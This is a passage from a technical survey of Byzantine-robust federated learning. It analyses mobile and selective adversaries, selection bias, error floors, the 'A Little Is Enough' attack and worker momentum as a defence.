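If the adversary chooses the faulty clients in each round after seeing the gradients, it can corrupt the clients whose random draws would have helped training most. The average of the remaining gradients is then biased by this selection, even if all clients have the same data. Su and colleagues point out that this invalidates the proof for bucketing, because the mean of a bucket without faulty clients is no longer unbiased.

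| Premise | Choice before training | Choice each round, before the gradients | Choice each round, after the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss function | holds | holds only if clients' data are alike | holds only if clients' data are alike |
| Unbiased honest average | holds | holds for that round's honest clients | fails if gradients are noisy |
| Informative past | holds | fails | fails |
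| At most f faulty clients | holds if all clients report | an added assumption | an added assumption |

Choosing the faulty clients late increases one of the two parts of the error much more than the other. Su and colleagues argue that (f, κ)-robustness would have to hold for every group of clients of the right size, which is hard to ensure unless extreme gradients are very rare. This seems too pessimistic about the aggregation error, because the definition by Allouah and colleagues already covers every group of n − f clients. Only the spread on the right-hand side of the inequality needs a new bound.

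Squared distances cannot be negative, so removing the f faulty clients cannot increase the sum of squared distances between the clients' true updates and the global gradient. The average over the remaining n − f clients is therefore at most n/(n − f) times the average over all n, and this factor is below 2 when fewer than half the clients are faulty. The honest clients' average squared distance from their own mean is no larger than their average squared distance from the global gradient.

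If σ² and G² are measured over all clients, the expected spread is at most (σ² + G²) · n/(n − f), no matter how late the adversary chooses the faulty clients. A late choice does more harm by increasing the distance between the honest average and the true gradient.

### A proof that lets the faulty set move

An attacker who changes targets is called a mobile adversary, an older term from distributed computing. It takes over some machines, later gives them up and moves to others, and the limit is on how many it controls at one time.

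Machine learning researchers disagree about how standard it is to assume a fixed faulty set. Su and colleagues call an adaptive choice of faulty machines standard in distributed computing. In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues say that the standard model keeps the identities of the faulty machines fixed.

*Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (Data and Diggavi, 2020) proves a result for a mobile adversary and clients with different data. All n clients report in every round, and just under a quarter of them may be faulty. The adversary may use everything it has learned so far to choose a new faulty set each round, but it must not change the set after observing that round's gradients.

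Without a fixed honest group, Data and Diggavi cannot aim for a low F_H, so they use the global loss F over all clients, including those currently faulty. To connect any honest group to F, they assume that every client's true gradient is within some distance K of the global gradient for every model. The average true gradient of any group of clients is then also within K of the global gradient.

This condition is stricter than a limit on G² because it applies to each client separately. For the four clients with averages 8, 9, 11 and 12, G² is 2.5 and K² is 4. Among a thousand clients, one very unusual client would hardly change G² but would determine K.

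The server keeps no record of earlier rounds, so it does not need them to be informative. In each round it filters out outlying gradients and estimates the mean of the rest. The filter is reliable only if the honest gradients do not vary too widely in any direction, which is harder to meet in a model with millions of parameters because there are so many directions.

Data and Diggavi bound this scatter by proving a theorem about random matrices that requires the honest gradients to be independent. The adversary therefore has to choose the faulty clients before it sees the gradients. Otherwise, whether one client stays honest could depend on the gradients the others drew, and the honest gradients would no longer be independent.

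The reason for this restriction disappears if every client computes its gradient from all of its data. The gradients are then not random, so an adversary who knows the data and the model can compute them in advance and gains nothing by waiting to see them. Data and Diggavi's guarantee holds with certainty for full gradients.

For random gradients, the guarantee can require a very large number of clients. Let s be the gap between one quarter and the faulty share f/n. The probability that the guarantee fails is at most

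T · exp(−s² · (n − f)/16).

Suppose 15% of the clients are faulty, so s = 0.1, and training lasts 1,000 rounds. With 10,000 clients, the formula gives a number above 1, which is no guarantee. With 100,000 clients, the number is practically zero.

The error floor is also high. It includes a term of order K² that does not shrink as the faulty share approaches zero. A plain average has no such floor when every client is honest and uses all of its data, so at least part of this term must come from a loose step in the proof. Gradient noise adds further terms, which clients can reduce by using more examples per round but not by training for longer.

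### A new faulty client or new behaviour

Data and Diggavi also assume that the adversary cannot alter the data stored on the clients it corrupts. Otherwise, an adversary that corrupted a different quarter of the clients in each round could spoil all the data in four rounds. Their result covers clients that recover fully once the adversary leaves.

A proof with a fixed faulty set still covers a client that stays under an attacker's control but misbehaves only occasionally, because a faulty client may send anything, including a correct gradient. When the attacker in the earlier example alternates between two groups of five devices, all ten therefore belong to the fixed faulty set, and the server must set f to 10 instead of 5. A rule that needs n > 2f then requires at least 21 clients instead of 11.

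A proof that assumes a fixed faulty set can still cover some changes over time by treating every client that is ever faulty as faulty from the start. This works well if the same few unreliable machines keep failing, but not if faults spread. If five of 100 clients fail in each round, and they are a different five each time, half of the clients have failed by the tenth round and all of them by the twentieth. Long before that, the proof already excludes the data of clients that have recovered.

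Sometimes a faulty machine and an honest one only swap identities. The honest data are then the same as before, so the loss function does not change, but the server's records now link each machine to the other's past.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues tolerate limited changes in which clients are faulty. Their server adds up each client's gradients over a window of rounds and excludes clients whose totals differ too much from the others. The proof requires the set of faulty clients to stay fixed only within a window, so the server can readmit all clients when a new window begins.

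They tested these resets on an image-classification task with ten clients, four of them faulty. The method stayed accurate when the server readmitted all clients every three or six passes through the training data, even under an attack designed to be hard to distinguish from gradient noise. Dorfman and colleagues object that there is no reason to expect the faulty set to change only at the end of a window.

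### Whether such adversaries are realistic

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that the literature greatly overestimates attackers. It found that papers on leading attacks assume the attacker controls up to 25% of clients, and papers on defences assume up to 50%. For a phone keyboard with about a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million devices.

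They consider much smaller shares plausible when many phones or similar devices train together. An attacker who only tampers with training data might reach 0.1% of the clients, and one who breaks into the devices and alters the updates directly might reach 0.01%, which for the same keyboard is 100,000 phones.

At the quoted price of about $25 per phone, 100,000 phones would cost an attacker $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to evade security software and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Someone with that much access could make money more directly through stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider who could reach more than 10% of the clients would probably control the server too, and then no aggregation rule would help.

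These costs make a mobile adversary even less plausible than a fixed one, because it has to keep capturing new devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider it impractical for an attacker to see the data of all clients. An adversary that inspects every honest gradient before choosing its targets would need similarly broad access.

Their experiments are less reassuring than their conclusion that plain averaging is highly robust at realistic levels of attack. On a handwritten character recognition task, tampering with the data of 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%. When 0.01% of clients manipulated their updates directly, accuracy fell to 73.4%. Elsewhere in the paper, they call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a working product.

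Robust rules did much better, losing less than one percentage point in most settings even with 1% of clients compromised. This supports using simple defences, but it does not show that servers need no defence.

The estimates of 0.1% and 0.01% come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised devices, and they concern deliberate attacks. The price of phones limits how many an attacker can afford, but not how many a defective software update can disable overnight. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that, for detection, an attack meant to lower overall accuracy looks no different from an arbitrary system failure. Most of the reasons that Dorfman and colleagues give for a changing faulty set involve such ordinary failures.

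Client sampling alone makes the faulty set vary, even under the conditions that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Suppose that 0.1% of a large population is compromised and the server samples 50 clients each round. A compromised client then appears in about one round in twenty, usually a different one each time.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that client dropout doesn't change robustness, because it affects honest and compromised clients equally. This is reasonable if clients drop out at random, but doubtful when dropout depends on their data, as in the earlier example of American and British English speakers.

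Random faults do not justify every adversary considered in the theory. A failed battery or a maintenance shutdown does not depend on the gradient a client is about to send, so it resembles a harmless choice made before the gradients exist. But a fault can depend on the gradient even without an attacker. For example, a program that crashes on very large numbers removes exactly the clients whose latest gradients were unusually large. A proof against an adversary who sees the gradients before choosing the faulty clients would cover this fault, though it would also allow for far more harmful choices than a crash is likely to produce.

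## Selection bias: choosing the faulty clients also chooses the honest ones

An adversary that sees the gradients before it picks the faulty clients can bias training without sending any false values. Suppose ten clients have identical data and the true gradient at the current model is 0. Each client computes its gradient on one random example and gets +1 or −1 with equal probability. In a typical round, five clients get each value, so the average is 0. The adversary then silences two of the clients that got +1. The remaining three +1s and five −1s average (3 − 5)/8 = −0.25.

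Every gradient that reaches the server is honest. A perfect aggregation rule, one that always returned the honest average, would have no aggregation error here and would still be wrong by 0.25. This systematic distance between the honest average and the true gradient is the selection bias. (The counts vary from round to round. Over all possible draws the bias comes to −0.247, because about one round in a hundred has fewer than two +1s to remove.)

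Suppose the training loss is x²/2, so its gradient is x, and the clients report x + 1 or x − 1. If the adversary removes two of the higher reports in every round, the average of the rest is typically x − 0.25, which is zero at x = 0.25. The model therefore settles around 0.25, although the loss is lowest at 0.

Suppose instead that the adversary must choose its two clients before training. The average of the other eight is still off by about 1/√8 ≈ 0.35 in a typical round, which is more than 0.25. But these errors are as often positive as negative, so the typical error falls to 0.035 when averaged over 100 rounds and to 0.0035 over 10,000. More clients also help. With 800 honest clients out of 1,000, the typical error in a single round is 0.035. Neither more rounds nor more clients help against an adversary that chooses after seeing the clients' values. If it silences 200 of 1,000 clients,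 the average is again (300 − 500)/800 = −0.25, and it will be about the same in the next round.

A Byzantine adversary can also make its two clients send false values. If both send −1, the server receives three +1s and seven −1s. A trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values keeps one +1 and five −1s and returns −0.67. Selection bias accounts for −0.25 of this and aggregation error for the other −0.42. An adversary that picked its two clients before seeing their values would typically get one of each sign, leaving four honest clients of each sign. The same false values would then produce −0.33, half the error in this example, and all of it would be aggregation error.

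### How far a choice can move the average

There is a limit to what the adversary can achieve by choosing. Let ḡ be the average of all n gradients before the adversary acts, and let V be their spread, the average squared distance from ḡ. The adversary removes a fraction ε = f/n of the clients. Write r for the average of the removed gradients and h for the average of the rest. The overall average is a weighted mix of the two,

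ḡ = ε·r + (1 − ε)·h,

so r and h lie on opposite sides of ḡ:

r − ḡ = −((1 − ε)/ε) · (h − ḡ).

In the example, the remaining gradients average 0.25 below ḡ and the removed ones 1 above it, a ratio of 0.8 to 0.2.

The average squared distance of any group from ḡ is at least the squared distance of the group's own average. Therefore

V ≥ ε‖r − ḡ‖² + (1 − ε)‖h − ḡ‖² = ((1 − ε)/ε) · ‖h − ḡ‖²,

and rearranging gives

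‖h − ḡ‖² ≤ (ε/(1 − ε)) · V.

So the average can move by at most √(ε/(1 − ε)) times the square root of the spread. The calculation involves no randomness, so this limit holds for any list of gradients and any way of choosing which to remove.

With ε = 0.2 and V = 1, the limit is 0.5, twice the shift in the example. The adversary reaches it when the removed gradients all have one value and the remaining gradients all have another. Suppose eight clients report −0.5 and two report 2. The average is 0 and the spread is 1, and silencing the two high reports moves the average to −0.5. The program mentioned earlier that crashes on very large numbers could silence high reports like these without an attacker.

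The average can shift in proportion to the square root of the share of clients removed, so removing even a small share can have a large effect. Removing 1% of clients can shift the average by 10% of the square root of the spread.

For random gradients, the expected spread is at most σ² + G², so the expected squared shift is at most (σ² + G²) · ε/(1 − ε). The starting point ḡ also differs from the true gradient, but this difference is ordinary sampling error and averages out over the rounds.

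### An adversary that only silences clients

Su and colleagues introduce an adversary that silences clients but never lies, to find out how much harm choosing which clients to silence can do on its own.

In each round of their model, the server picks n clients at random, and each draws fresh examples. The adversary knows all the loss functions, everything that happened in earlier rounds, and every example any client has drawn, including in the current round. It then silences some of the clients the server picked. The silenced clients may together hold at most a fraction ε of the average amount of data used per round, which limits the adversary to εn clients if all hold equal amounts.

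The server runs a slightly modified federated averaging. The standard method divides by the number of replies, so each remaining client counts for more when others are missing. Here client i keeps a fixed weight wᵢ regardless of who else replies, and the server multiplies the weighted sum by a constant to compensate for the clients it did not pick. A silent client therefore has the same effect as one that sends an update of zero. The server does not need to know ε.

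With fixed weights, the update lacks exactly what the silenced clients would have contributed. When each client computes one gradient gᵢ, the missing part is

Dₜ = the sum of wᵢgᵢ over the clients silenced in round t.

Su and colleagues call this missing sum the selection bias. It differs somewhat from a shift in the average. In the example with ten clients of weight 1/10, Dₜ is 0.2, and the weighted sum is −0.2, while the average of the eight replies is −0.25. The model still settles at 0.25. The two measures differ more when the true gradient is large. If it were 10 and the adversary silenced two clients at random, Dₜ would be about 2, but the expected average of the remaining gradients would still be 10. The server would take a shorter step in the right direction.

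Their limit on Dₜ follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

‖Dₜ‖² ≤ (sum of wᵢ over the silenced clients) · (sum of wᵢ‖gᵢ‖² over all the clients picked).

The first factor is small because the adversary can silence only a limited share of the data. The second factor includes every client that the server picked, so it does not depend on the adversary's choice, and its expected value is the same as if there were no adversary. Measured against the total weight of a full round, the expected length of Dₜ is at most

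√ε · (B‖∇F‖ + G + σ).

The constant B comes from a looser heterogeneity condition, under which the weighted average of ‖∇Fᵢ‖² is at most B²‖∇F‖² + G². Setting B = 1 gives the usual condition that the weighted average squared distance between the client gradients and the global gradient is at most G². A larger B lets the client gradients differ more where the global gradient is large.

### The error floor

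The rest of the proof adds up the rounds in the usual way, with F as the loss of all clients, including any that are silent. A step lowers the loss by an amount proportional to ‖∇F‖². The bias can undo an amount proportional to ‖∇F‖ · √ε(G + σ). As long as the gradient is much longer than √ε(G + σ), the progress outweighs the bias. Near that length the bias can cancel the progress, so the squared gradient ends up at most of order

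ε(G² + σ²).

Training approaches this floor at a rate of 1/√T, the fastest rate possible for any method that uses noisy gradients on losses with many local minima.

The result requires smooth losses, gradients that are unbiased before the adversary acts, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. The server keeps the model from a random round, which the adversary must not know. The theorem also requires √ε · B < 0.8. With B = 1, the adversary may silence up to 64% of a round, but with B = 2 only 16%. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable, because Su and colleagues show that no method can guarantee a finite error when εB² is greater than 1, unless the losses have extra structure such as strong convexity.

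A strongly convex loss has a single minimum and curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. For such losses, they prove that the squared distance to the best model ends up at most of order ε(G² + σ²)/μ², with a faster convergence rate of 1/T. This result requires a stricter condition, B√ε < 0.8μ/L. If the steepest curvature, L, is ten times μ and B = 1, the adversary must silence less than 0.64% of the clients in a round for the bound to hold.

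They also prove that no method can do better than this floor by more than a constant factor. For any method and any number of rounds, there are losses and an adversary for which the expected squared gradient is at least

ε(G² + σ²) / (8(1 − ε)),

which is never below ε(G² + σ²)/8. The losses in the proof are simple quadratics, so the floor does not arise from the difficulty of training neural networks.

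The proof constructs two situations that look the same to the server. Both have ten clients with identical data, ε = 0.2 and σ² = 1. In situation A, every client always reports the gradient x, and the best model is x = 0. In situation B, eight clients report x and two, picked at random each round, report x + 2.5. The average gradient is then x + 0.5, so the best model is x = −0.5. The variance of a client's gradient is 0.2 × 0.8 × 2.5² = 1.

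In situation B the adversary always silences the two clients that drew the unusual gradient, and in situation A it silences any two. Either way, the server receives reports from eight clients, all equal to x. For any model it chooses, the lengths of the gradient in the two situations, |x| and |x + 0.5|, add up to at least 0.5, so one of them is at least 0.25 and its square is at least 0.0625. Longer training does not help, because the server never receives evidence about which situation it is in.

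If the same two clients report x + 2.5 in every round, the construction shows the floor caused by heterogeneity, with G² = 1 in place of σ² = 1. An adversary with a fixed faulty set can also produce this floor, and Karimireddy and colleagues already proved a bound of order εG² for that case in their bucketing paper. The noise floor requires a faulty set that changes. If the adversary had to keep the same two clients while the unusual gradients moved from client to client, the other eight would sometimes report x + 2.5, and the server could learn how often this happens.

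The construction is somewhat artificial because exactly two of the ten clients draw the unusual gradient in each round. If clients drew independently, sometimes more than two would draw it, and the adversary couldn't silence them all. This hardly matters when there are many clients and the adversary can silence well over the average number that draw the unusual gradient. Suppose each of 1,000 clients independently draws it with probability 10%, and the adversary can silence 20% of clients. The number of unusual gradients averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so it practically never exceeds the 200 that the adversary can silence.

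More importantly, the theorem assumes that a silenced gradient is lost for good. It does not cover a client that keeps its gradient through the silent round and sends it later as part of a running average, which is possible only if the fault leaves the client's memory intact.

The lower bound also applies to clients that lie, because a Byzantine client can choose to stay silent, but the upper bound does not, because the method that achieves it takes a weighted sum, which a single lying client can move anywhere. Later work by some of the same researchers has continued to study absent clients. *Federated Learning Under Adversarial Silence Attacks*, the journal version by Su, Xiang and colleagues, describes the threat as "client silence attacks". Xiang and colleagues study clients that come and go with probabilities that differ between clients and change over time, which is a milder threat than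 an adversary that reads each gradient before choosing which clients to silence.

### What the experiments tested

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Su and colleagues divided the images among 100 clients so unevenly that most of each client's images came from a few classes. The server picked ten clients per round for 2,000 rounds. The adversary silenced up to eight of the ten in one set of runs and up to two in another.

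When eight clients were silent, the altered versions of federated averaging and FedProx, which keeps each client's model close to the server's, performed best. They outperformed both unaltered methods and MIFA, which reuses each client's last update while that client is absent. The geometric median and centred clipping, which shortens updates far from the current estimate, did much worse, with or without bucketing. When only two clients were silent, the differences mostly disappeared. The altered FedProx was the most accurate averaging method, and the robust rules did about as well, except for the plain geometric median.

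This is weak evidence about selection bias because the adversary chose clients using a list from separate trial runs instead of their current gradients. The list contained the clients whose gradients had changed most between two points in those runs, and the adversary silenced them whenever the server picked them. The trial runs used different random draws from the actual run, so the list could reflect differences in clients' data but not which examples clients drew in the actual run. The experiment therefore tested selection based on data differences, which produce the G² part of the floor, but not selection based on the random draws, which produce the σ² part.

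The comparison with robust rules was also uneven. Clients took 25 local steps per round for federated averaging and one for the robust rules, which also used old updates for every absent client. When two of ten clients reply, the altered averaging's fixed weights make the step a fifth as long as usual, which could by itself explain the smoother training the researchers observed.

The settings listed in the 2023 version do not fit the reported attack either. The target list contained 35 of the 100 clients, so a random sample of ten would include 3.5 targets on average, and eight or more in only about 0.3% of rounds. Yet the paper reports that only two clients took part in each round, which would require eight of the ten to be targets. Either the list was longer or the procedure differed from the description.

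In another experiment on artificial data, clients held very different amounts of data and the adversary could silence up to 90% of the clients in a round. The altered and unaltered methods reached similar accuracy, but the altered ones had a lower training loss. MIFA failed to converge, and the robust rules fluctuated throughout. Clients used all their data for every gradient, so the gradient noise σ² was zero and the adversary could not have exploited it even if it had inspected the gradients.

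### Whether robust rules overlook selection bias

Su and colleagues write that research on Byzantine clients has largely overlooked selection bias. This is mostly true of the convergence proofs, but the early proofs by Chen and colleagues and a few others did allow for an adversary that picks clients in response to the past. These proofs controlled the honest gradients at every possible model at once, so the adversary could not gain by steering training towards an unusual model. Su and colleagues argue that this analysis fails when clients' data differ.

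Data and Diggavi came closest to closing the gap, but their mobile adversary must choose the faulty clients before it sees the round's gradients. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) still states the goal in the older way, as minimising the average loss of the honest clients, which assumes a fixed honest group.

The criticism applies less well to the aggregation rules themselves. The proof for bucketing, for example, requires that a bucket without faulty clients has the same mean as all the honest updates, on average over the random grouping. Su and colleagues give a counterexample with four clients holding the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, of which the adversary can corrupt one. The server forms two random pairs. After seeing them, the adversary corrupts the client with the smaller number in the pair with the larger mean. If the pairs are {1,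 2} and {3, 4}, it corrupts the client holding 3. The clean bucket then has a mean of 1.5, while the three honest numbers average 2.33. Over all three possible pairings, the clean bucket averages 2 and the honest numbers about 2.6.

This attack works only if the adversary knows the pairs before it chooses its client. A server can prevent that by shuffling after the updates arrive. Suppose the adversary sees the four numbers but not the pairs, and corrupts the 4. Its partner is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, so the clean bucket has a mean of 2.5, 2 or 1.5. These average 2, the mean of the honest numbers, so the clean bucket is a fair sample of the honest updates and the requirement of the proof holds again. Selection bias remains, however, because the honest updates are no longer a fair sample of all the clients, whose original numbers average 2.5.

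The objection to (f, κ)-robustness is similar. As explained earlier, the definition already covers every group of n − f clients, so the guarantee on aggregation error survives a late choice. It is then possible to compare the two errors directly. Relative to the square root of the spread V of all n gradients, the rule's output can be at most

√(κ/(1 − ε)) from the honest average,

and the honest average can be at most

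√(ε/(1 − ε)) from the average of all n gradients.

With five faulty clients out of 100, selection bias is at most 0.23, while the proven coefficients allow an aggregation error of 0.61 for the trimmed mean and 2.2 for the median. The limit on selection bias is smaller than the allowed aggregation error for every rule, because κ is always at least f/(n − 2f), which is larger than ε. Accounting for selection bias therefore at most doubles the distance that the guarantee allows.

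Combining the two limits also gives a bound for the case where all n clients report, which the theorem on silent clients does not cover. If the rule has a κ of order f/n, as the trimmed mean does when faults are few, the two squared errors sum to order ε(G² + σ²). Summing over the rounds gives an error floor of the same order, even if the adversary sees the clients' updates before choosing which clients to corrupt and what false updates they send. By the lower bound, no method can improve on that order, so a standard robust rule tolerates selection bias about as well as possible, although its original convergence proofs assume a fixed faulty set.

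A late choice does change whether the noise part of the error can disappear. When clients have identical data, G² is zero, and with a fixed faulty set and worker momentum the error vanishes as training goes on. If the adversary instead chooses after seeing the gradients, and the chosen clients' gradients are lost, the error stays at or above εσ²/8 however long training lasts.

Losing the fixed set matters less when clients' data differ greatly. If G² is nine times σ², the noise adds only about a tenth to the error floor that heterogeneity would produce anyway. The loss matters most when all clients draw from the same data, which theorists usually consider the easiest setting.

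### Larger batches, lighter tails and a less informed adversary

If each client averages its gradient over b independent examples, the noise variance falls from σ² to σ²/b, and the error floor falls to the order of ε(G² + σ²/b). When the faulty set is fixed, the server can average out the noise with either larger batches or more rounds. More rounds cannot lower the floor if the adversary sees the gradients before choosing which clients are faulty, so reducing the noise term a hundredfold requires a hundred times as many examples per client in every round.

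Large models can require much larger batches. In Data and Diggavi's result for their less informed adversary, all the noise terms are inversely proportional to the batch size b, but one of them also grows with the ratio of model parameters to clients. With a million parameters and 10,000 clients, that term is more than 100 times larger, so the batch has to be more than 100 times larger to compensate.

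Larger batches do not reduce G², but personalised models might. Toso and colleagues let each client fit its own final layer on top of a shared part of the model. They show that the honest clients' gradients for the shared part then differ only by errors that shrink with more data per client or more rounds. An adversary choosing which clients are faulty would therefore have smaller differences to exploit. However, their goal is defined by the honest clients' losses, so it is unclear how much of the result would hold when the faulty set changes over time.

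The shape of the noise also matters. The worst case in the lower bound depends on rare, large gradients, which the adversary can remove completely. If extreme gradients are less common, removing the top few changes the average less. The table shows how far the adversary can shift the average of many clients in a one-parameter model, measured in standard deviations of the noise.

| Share of clients silenced | Noise of +1 or −1 | Normally distributed noise | Worst possible noise |
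|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The floor depends on the square of these numbers. When 1% of clients are silenced, it is about 0.01σ² in the worst case and 0.0007σ² for normal noise. Light tails therefore lower the floor a lot when few clients are faulty and much less when a fifth are, but never to zero.

In a model with many parameters, the possible bias also depends on how concentrated the noise is. The part of the bias that repeats from round to round points in a single direction, and it cannot be larger than the bias the adversary could achieve by choosing clients for that direction alone. The relevant quantity is therefore the noise variance in the worst single direction, which can be far below the total σ². If the noise were spread evenly and independently over a million parameters, the variance in any one direction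 would be a millionth of the total. The construction of Su and colleagues puts all the noise in one direction. Noise in real training presumably lies between these extremes, so σ² may greatly overstate the danger for a large network.

If the adversary had to choose the faulty clients before the clients drew their examples, it could not select by noise, and the selection bias in the opening example would vanish. It could still select by differences in data, silencing the clients whose data pull in a particular direction round after round. The part of the floor that is of order εG² would remain.

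Few attackers could read every client's gradient before choosing whom to silence, but an attacker can do much of the same damage by seeing only some of them. Suppose it controls four of the ten clients in the opening example, sees only their gradients, and silences at most two of them in each round, always ones that drew +1. The average then shifts by 0.19, about three quarters of the shift it could cause if it saw all ten. A server that never notices more than two failures at a time might set f to 2, but proofs that assume a fixed faulty set would need f to be at least 4, to cover every client the attacker controls, as with the attacker that rotated its ten devices.

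## Why robust training needs memory, and how changing faults corrupt it

Even a fixed set of faulty clients that sees no gradients in advance can do lasting harm. If the server judges each round on its own, these clients can bias the model because gradient noise makes their updates hard to distinguish from honest ones.

Suppose ten clients have identical data and four of them are faulty throughout. The noise in each honest gradient is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. In every round, the four faulty clients send the true gradient plus 0.3σ. About 38% of honest gradients are higher than that, so no single message looks odd, but the faulty clients' errors are always in the same direction.

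The plain mean is then off by 0.12σ on average, and the median by about 0.25σ. The median equals the faulty value exactly in about 70% of rounds, because four identical values near the middle of the sorted list are likely to include the median. If the loss is x²/2, the model settles around x = −0.25σ instead of 0, however long training lasts.

### "A Little Is Enough"

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg published an attack of this kind, called "A Little Is Enough", in 2019. The faulty clients compute the mean and standard deviation of the honest gradients for each parameter, then all send the mean shifted by a multiple of the standard deviation. They use tables of the normal distribution to choose the largest multiple that keeps their values within the honest clients' ordinary variation. Allen-Zhu and colleagues calculated a multiple of at most 0.3 for four faulty clients out of ten, and about 1.5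 for 24 out of 50.

They also tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, four of them faulty. Training on the honest gradients alone reached 91.7% accuracy. Under attack, the median, the geometric median and Krum all ended at about 21% or 22%. Krum allows fewer than four faulty clients out of ten, but it reached only 22.4% with three. Each client used ten images per round, which makes the noise large and the attack strong.

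The attack is much easier to see over many rounds. In the ten-client example, an honest client's errors partly cancel, so their sum after 100 rounds is typically about 10σ, while a faulty client's errors add up to 30σ. In Allen-Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the summed gradients of any two honest clients were between 5.3 and 6.3 apart by round 100, while those of an honest and a faulty client were at least 12.5 apart.

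### The lower bound for methods without memory

Karimireddy and colleagues proved in *Learning from History* that no rule for judging single rounds can solve this problem. Their theorem covers every permutation-invariant method, meaning one whose output stays the same when the clients' names are shuffled independently in each round. Every method that uses only the current round's gradients is permutation-invariant, and this includes all the standard aggregation rules.

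The setting is the one described earlier, with a fixed faulty set, one shared loss F and independent, unbiased honest gradients. Here F is also smooth and μ-strongly convex, and the variance of an honest gradient is at most σ². The faulty clients know everything the honest ones compute. If

f ≥ 4(1 + ln T),

then for every permutation-invariant method there is a loss of this kind on which the model after T rounds has an expected excess loss of at least

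c · (f/n) · σ²/μ,

where c is a fixed positive constant. More rounds do not reduce this error. The condition on f is mild for a large population, since 1,000 rounds require 32 faulty clients and a million rounds require 60. It does mean that the theorem says nothing directly about experiments with ten clients.

The proof builds two situations that produce the same lists of gradients. Suppose there are 200 clients, with σ = 1 and μ = 1. In situation A every client is honest, and each reports x with probability 96% and x − 5 with probability 4%. The average gradient is x − 0.2, so the best model is x = 0.2. In situation B the true gradient is always x, so the best model is x = 0, but 48 clients are faulty. In each round, the attacker draws a random number from the distribution of the number of x − 5 reports in situation A, then has that many faulty clients send x − 5 and the other faulty clients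 send x.

The number of unusual reports averages 8, with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so the attacker almost never needs more than its 48 clients. A server that ignores which client sent each report receives the same kind of list in both situations, so its model must be at least 0.1 away from the best model in one of them.

A server that counts each client's unusual reports can tell the two situations apart. After 100 rounds it has received about 800 unusual reports. In situation A, clients have sent about four each on average, and only three or so of the 200 have sent none. In situation B, 48 clients have sent about 17 each and the other 152 have sent none.

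The tally works because it records which client sent what. A server that stores only its own past outputs, for example to average the medians of the last 100 rounds, is still permutation-invariant. Averaging smooths those outputs but doesn't remove their error, because the error points in the same direction every round.

Now suppose the attacker in situation B can control a different 48 clients in each round. It picks the senders of x − 5 at random from all 200, so after 100 rounds the tally looks just like the one in situation A. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that if the faulty set can change every round, the lower bound applies to all methods, with or without memory.

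This result does not depend on selection bias. Every honest gradient in situation B equals the true gradient, so the honest average is exact whichever clients are faulty. The attacker also chooses its clients without looking at any gradients. An adversary that only silences clients needs to see the gradients to maintain the noise part of the error floor, but one that sends false values can maintain it by choosing clients at random.

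Situation A also shows that noise can make a rule give the wrong result even when no client is faulty. The median discards the rare −5s in every round and settles at x = 0. Karimireddy and colleagues found the same effect with handwritten digits when each class was half as common as the one before. Sixteen honest clients each computed gradients on one image at a time. The median and the geometric median reached no more than 75% accuracy, which is the combined share of the two most common classes, because the gradients for the other eight looked like outliers.

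### Ways round the bound

The theorem applies only when the noise persists. *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantines* (2022) presents a permutation-invariant method that still converges because its noise shrinks to zero during training. In most rounds, each client reports how its gradient has changed since the previous model, and occasionally it computes a gradient on all of its data. As the model settles, these changes and their noise shrink, so faulty clients can no longer hide harmful updates in the noise. The method requires a fixed set of examples that clients can go through in full. Dorfman and colleagues object that guarantees of this type cover the loss on those examples, not on new data.

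*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) still cites the lower bound and lists bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing among the ways to alleviate it. This seems to overstate what both techniques do. They rearrange the gradients of a single round without using any client's past, so adding either one alone to a permutation-invariant method leaves it permutation-invariant. Allouah and colleagues themselves relied on worker momentum to remove the noise.

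### Worker momentum

With worker momentum, honest client i updates the running average mᵢ that it sends to the server as follows:

mᵢ,ₜ = (1 − β) · gᵢ,ₜ + β · mᵢ,ₜ₋₁.

Here gᵢ,ₜ is its new gradient in round t, and β is a number between 0 and 1. A gradient from k rounds ago has weight (1 − β)βᵏ. The client therefore averages over roughly the last 1/(1 − β) rounds, which is 10 rounds for β = 0.9 and 100 for β = 0.99. (Older rounds still carry a little over a third of the weight.)

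Noise from different rounds is independent and partly cancels. Once the average has been running for a while, its variance is

σ² · (1 − β)/(1 + β).

The standard deviation falls from σ to 0.23σ for β = 0.9 and to 0.07σ for β = 0.99, but a steady push does not shrink. The push of 0.3σ, which was hidden among single gradients, now puts the faulty value 1.3 standard deviations from the true gradient at β = 0.9 and 4.2 at β = 0.99. To stay hidden at β = 0.99, the attacker would have to cut its push to about 0.02σ.

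The price is delay, because old gradients belong to old models. If the model has moved a long way in the last 100 rounds, their average is out of date. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore tie the momentum to the step size η by setting 1 − β = 8Lη, so a longer memory goes with smaller steps. With both 1 − β and η shrinking like 1/√T, they prove that the average squared gradient is at most of order

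σ · √((1 + f)/(nT)).

This goes to zero as T grows, so there is no error floor when all clients draw from the same data. The theorem holds for any aggregation rule whose squared error is at most proportional to f/n times the spread among honest clients.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, every aggregation rule they applied to single gradients lost a good deal of accuracy to the "A Little Is Enough" attack. Momentum generally improved accuracy for all of them. In both the proof and the experiments, the same clients were faulty throughout.

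### What a recovered client still carries

Once a client recovers, it computes correct gradients again, but its momentum, a running average, still includes the bad ones. After k honest rounds, a fraction βᵏ of the error present when the fault ended remains. At β = 0.9, 35% remains after 10 rounds, and at β = 0.99, 37% remains after 100.

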